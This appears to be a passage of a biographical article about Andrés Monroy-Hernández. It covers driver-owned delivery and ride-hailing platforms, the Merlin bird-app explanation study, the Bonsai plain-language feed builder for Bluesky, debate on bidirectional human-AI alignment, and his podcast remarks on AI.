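Better data can help drivers bargain with Uber, but Uber still owns the platform. Monroy-Hernández also wants drivers and couriers to have platforms of their own. His OpenCourier project is an open protocol for locally owned delivery services. A protocol is a shared set of rules for exchanging information, like the one that lets people with different email providers write to each other. With a common protocol, small services could stay independent without each designing everything from scratch.

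Driver-owned ride-hailing services need more than software to attract customers. Some places already have such services, but riders and drivers may not know about them, Monroy-Hernández told Princeton Alumni Weekly. His lab is therefore building an app that opens the nearest one. He compares using it to buying from a farmers' market instead of Walmart. Most people still shop at supermarkets, and local ride services may face a similar difficulty. They need enough drivers to keep waiting times short and enough customers to keep those drivers busy.

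Colorado has such a service, the Drivers Cooperative, whose representatives supported the 20 percent cap. That suggests they think a platform can run on 20 percent of the fare, which Uber says it cannot do. But a cooperative still has to pay for insurance, which cooperative ownership does not make cheaper.

Monroy-Hernández also suggests that riders talk with their drivers about fares, which requires no new software. He often tells his driver what he paid for the trip and asks how much of it the driver received. Drivers in Colorado had been afraid to start that conversation themselves.

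## Research and public statements on human-centered AI

In the summer of 2022, Monroy-Hernández and four other researchers asked users of Merlin, a birdwatching app with more than a million downloads, what they wanted to know about its AI. Merlin suggests which bird is in a photo or sound recording. Researchers in explainable AI had already developed many ways to show why a system gives a particular answer, but *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) argued that these methods often reflected what researchers could build more than what users needed. Sunnie Kim of Princeton was the first author and Monroy-Hernández the last. The paper appeared at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in April 2023.

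The 20 participants ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who did not know Merlin used AI to people who developed AI systems at work. In hour-long video interviews, the researchers showed them three of Merlin's real answers: a correct one, a mistake an experienced birder might make, and a mistake no person would make. Each answer came with four kinds of explanation. Because the researchers had no access to Merlin's model, they made up the explanations and told the participants so.

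| Explanation | What the user sees | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | The user's photo, with the areas that mattered most in red | Some found it intuitive, but many complained that it just highlighted the whole bird |
| Examples | Similar photos from the training data | Easy to understand, but did not show which features counted |
| Concepts | A list of features, such as a long beak, with a number for each | Close to how birders teach each other, but the numbers put some people off |
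| Prototypes | Boxes around parts of the bird, each matched to a part of a training photo | The favorite of 14 participants, though some found it cluttered |

Participants said they were curious about almost everything to do with the AI, but half would not go far out of their way to learn more. One preferred not to know how it worked because "I don't want to ruin the mystique." All 20 wanted information they could use, and eight asked that the app show how confident it was.

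Seven participants would use explanations to decide when to trust the app, the purpose researchers usually have in mind. Fourteen hoped to learn to identify birds on their own. Four wanted to learn how to give Merlin better photos and recordings, which is where the paper gets its title. One of them already picked photos taken from the side and raised the contrast before uploading them. Three participants who knew a lot about AI wanted to send corrections to the developers, for example by tapping a box that showed part of a tree instead of the bird.

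Participants reacted to mock-ups and did not use the explanations outdoors, so the study does not show whether the explanations would help people identify more birds or know when to doubt the app. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would teach beginners the wrong bird. Kim and colleagues took this concern seriously because people in recent experiments had tended to believe an AI's answer when it came with an explanation. Merlin is also a hobby app, and a doctor checking a diagnosis may want something different.

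The interviews took place a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which none of the four mock-ups did. Two participants had asked whether the explanations would show how the app really reached its answer, and the same question applies to a chatbot's explanations of its own answers.

### Bonsai

Three years later, Monroy-Hernández worked on Bonsai, a system that lets people build their own social media feed by describing it in plain language. The first author of the Bonsai paper, Omar El Malki, was a visiting student at Princeton. Monroy-Hernández's other coauthors were Horta Ribeiro and Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, a postdoctoral researcher at CITP.

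Most large platforms choose posts by predicting what each user will watch, like or comment on, which keeps people on the site. When Meta tested feeds closer to chronological order in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. But people often regret how they spent that time. In *BONSAI*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) aimed to base feeds on what users say they want instead of what they click on.

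In *What happens when social media users take back control?*, Schwarz (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for funny posts about dogs and news of the English football club Arsenal, but nothing distressing or political. Bonsai would handle this request in four stages.

The first is planning. A language model (GPT-4o in the study) turns the request into a few search words, such as "dogs" and "Arsenal", and looks for them in a database of 1,277 feeds, 300 lists and 205 starter packs (sets of accounts on one subject). It also drafts one set of rules for posts to include and another for posts to limit. The user can edit all of this, and decides whether political posts should appear less often or never.

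Bonsai then collects posts from the chosen sources. It starts with up to 100 posts per source from the past 96 hours and checks for new ones every 30 minutes.

In the curating stage, the model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's rules, and Bonsai drops posts that score 0. A good dog joke might get a 9. If the user has banned politics, a joke about a president's dog would probably get a 0, because the researchers instructed the model to exclude anything even loosely related to a banned topic. They also instructed it to keep most posts that match no rule, for variety. If an Arsenal fan writes about gardening, the post will probably get a 3 or 4 and stay in the feed, unless the user adds a rule against all other subjects.

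Finally, Bonsai ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity. Relevance is the score from the previous stage. Popularity is the number of likes, plus twice the replies and three times the reposts. Bonsai combines the three rankings as follows:

Final score = (relevance weight × relevance rank) + (recency weight × recency rank) + (popularity weight × popularity rank)

The weights add up to 1, and the post with the lowest score comes first. Suppose the dog joke ranks 1st for relevance, 10th for recency and 4th for popularity, while an Arsenal match report ranks 3rd, 2nd and 7th. With equal weights, the joke scores 5 and the report 4, so the report appears higher. If relevance had a weight of 0.8 and the other two had 0.1 each, the joke would score 2.2 and the report 3.3, so the joke would come first. Users choose the weights from four presets, such as "Fresh", which favors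 recent posts.

### What Bonsai's users gained and what it cost them

Fifteen users of the social network Bluesky tried Bonsai in July and August 2025. They had access to it for 12 days on average and gave interviews before and after. They built 36 feeds in total, of which 20 combined several subjects and 15 included instructions to exclude certain content.

Several participants found posts they would otherwise have missed. One said, "This is the most interesting my feed has been in a while." This participant had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw political posts, but Bonsai showed researchers' posts about their work and left out their political ones. Another liked being able to reply to a post or repost it without worrying that the platform would show them more like it.

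Getting started with Bonsai was easy. One participant who had built feeds with other tools guessed that a feed that took five minutes in Bonsai would have taken hours with those tools. Improving a feed took more work. Four participants put in a lot of effort and thought it was worth it, while five made few changes and were satisfied. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. One of these six had asked for posts from people nearby, but Bonsai has no location data and did not make that clear.

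Some participants did not know how to describe what they wanted, or felt uneasy about writing it down. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but thought it was wrong to put this in writing when the people living through the conflict could not tune it out. Another wanted more control over the feed but admitted, "I also want to continue to be lazy."

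Casual users would probably put in even less effort than these 15 participants, who had volunteered, mostly in response to posts on Bluesky and in Slack groups. Most were academics, and the researchers paid them $50 and walked them through building their first feed. Six were still disappointed at first, so someone who opens an app just to pass the time may give up right away. The participants most willing to keep refining their feeds tended to have used similar tools before or to want something very specific. El Malki told Schwarz that not all users are ready to make this effort, and the team sees making Bonsai easier for casual users as a subject for further research.

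Bonsai's benefits might also be smaller on other platforms. El Malki and colleagues acknowledge that Bluesky's own engagement-based feeds are weaker than those of larger platforms, so it was easier for Bonsai to improve on them. One participant said Twitter already gave them a really good feed because they were careful about what they clicked on.

The study also adds to what Kim and colleagues had learned about explanations. Bonsai's users could see and edit the settings behind their feeds, and most understood the general process. But they had trouble telling which source a post came from. One participant did not know whether to remove a search or give it more weight, because Bonsai did not show what the search contributed. El Malki and colleagues suggest letting users trace a post back to the rule that let it in and preview the effect of a change. Merlin's users had also wanted explanations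 they could act on. Both studies relied on interviews with small groups of volunteers, and neither measured whether better explanations led to better results.

### Why Bonsai needs an open platform

Bonsai has to collect posts from a social network and show users its own feed. On Bluesky, outside developers can do both without the company's permission. The same design could in theory work on YouTube, X or Instagram, but only if their owners gave outsiders that access. Developers cannot add controls to Bluesky's app, however, so participants had to leave it whenever they wanted to change a feed, which several found inconvenient.

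Large companies may offer something similar. In March 2026, Bluesky introduced Attie, a separate app that builds feeds from plain-language requests, according to Slashdot's *Bluesky's Newest Product*. Instagram and Threads have announced more control over topics, and Elon Musk has promised that X users will be able to adjust their feeds by asking the platform's chatbot, Grok. El Malki and colleagues warn that companies could use such features for show, pointing to controls that few people use while the main feed stays the same.

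Bonsai would also be too slow and expensive on a big platform because it runs every post through a large language model for each user. The researchers expect a commercial version to use language models mainly to work out what users want and leave most of the sorting to cheaper software.

*Governing Together* (2026), another paper that Monroy-Hernández co-wrote, is about social media that communities run for themselves.

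### Bidirectional human-AI alignment

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and values that people intend. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, argues that this is only half the task. It defines bidirectional alignment as two connected processes: fitting AI to people, and helping people understand, criticize, work with and adapt to AI.

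A familiar example of the first is training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. Bonsai also fits, because its users write the rules that the AI applies. For the second, *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), a paper on refining the behavior of language models, mentions explanations that help people judge how far to trust an AI. The Merlin user who learned to upload photos taken from the side is a modest example of a person adapting.

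Shen and colleagues object to treating alignment as a one-way process that developers can finish before release. People disagree about what they want from AI, and their preferences may change as they use it. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* cites research on "criteria drift", in which people revise their standards as they see more of a model's output. Similarly, one Bonsai participant compared a good feed to a judge's famous remark about pornography, that he could not define it but knew it when he saw it. A system that followed only this person's first description would probably miss much of what they wanted.

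This is a good argument for letting people correct an AI after release, but the contrast with other research is easy to overstate because developers already retrain models in response to how people use them. The proposal's second direction is more distinctive and also easier to criticize.

Asking people to adapt to a biased or unreliable system may excuse its developer from fixing it. The closest published version of this objection is about AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) looks at users who try to talk their companions out of discriminatory statements. It warns that relying on users to correct companions could help companies evade their own duty to reduce bias. Correcting a companion can also upset users, and long exposure may make biased statements seem normal.

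Shen and colleagues have a partial answer to the charge that they want people simply to put up with flawed systems. In their framework, adapting includes criticizing an AI, and they want people to be able to recognize risky behavior in real use and stop it. But this answer works only where people have the power to change something. Bonsai's users could rewrite a rule, whereas Merlin's users could only take a better photo, and Uber's drivers cannot change how the company sets fares. It also leaves open who is responsible when users notice a problem and the developer does nothing.

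The idea is also hard to test because it is so broad. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a follow-up workshop, still lists how to measure bidirectional alignment as an open question. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which mutual adaptation improved joint performance by 46 percent and made the system 23 percent more robust in unfamiliar conditions. However, the researchers used simulated stand-ins instead of people, so the results do not show how real users would adapt. They also ask how far an AI should be allowed to shape human behavior, a question that one-way alignment raises less directly.

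Monroy-Hernández was one of 11 authors of *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a discussion session at the 2025 CHI conference. Its abstract describes existing alignment research as mostly static, one-way and centered on AI, and calls for experts from HCI, AI and the social sciences to work together. The session drew more than 100 people and filled its room. He was also one of 15 organizers of a workshop with the same title (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The workshop received more than 100 submissions.

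Monroy-Hernández has endorsed the general case for bidirectional alignment, but other people developed the framework. He did not co-write the 24-author review that set it out or the version published later as *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), and he did not sign the 2026 workshop proposal.

### What he has said about AI

In December 2022, on *Brains, Black Holes, and Beyond*, a podcast by Princeton's student newspaper, Aldoubosh and Kim asked Monroy-Hernández how scientists were dealing with biased AI systems. He answered that some communities, such as the Mennonites, wait to see how a technology develops before they accept it. He saw ad blockers as a technical version of the same approach, since they let people refuse something they dislike, and cited Europe's privacy law, which allows heavy fines, as a legal version.

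He then returned to Lessig's four forces of code, law, norms and markets, and pointed out that a product can succeed in the market and still be bad for society. He said he did not actively work on AI bias himself, but pointed to Olga Russakovsky, a co-author of the Merlin study, who was examining bias in the data used to train AI. He thought collecting more representative data from different parts of the world was promising.

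In the episode, which the producers billed as covering creative uses of AI, Monroy-Hernández talked mostly about people being creative with technology in general. He wanted more people to see technology as something they can make and shape to their own benefit, "as opposed to something that you passively accept." His main example was Scratch, and he was also exploring a version of it for augmented reality.

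Aldoubosh and Kim also asked Monroy-Hernández where society was heading. He expected something between utopia and dystopia. He hoped more people would have a voice and a part in making technology, but feared that technology would make racism, discrimination and inequality worse. He thought good design could make such harms harder to commit, though probably not impossible.

He was sometimes disappointed that people observe the problems with technology without working on better versions. He told listeners that philosophers, designers and social scientists could contribute too, not just engineers, and that even downloading an app means taking part in a system they may not agree with. In the interview, he did not discuss catastrophic risk, a pause in AI development or the regulation of frontier models.

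By 2026, when he spoke to Schwarz about Bonsai, he had his own alternative to offer. He hoped a more open social media ecosystem would let "many flowers bloom", and that closed platforms would also come to allow many different uses.
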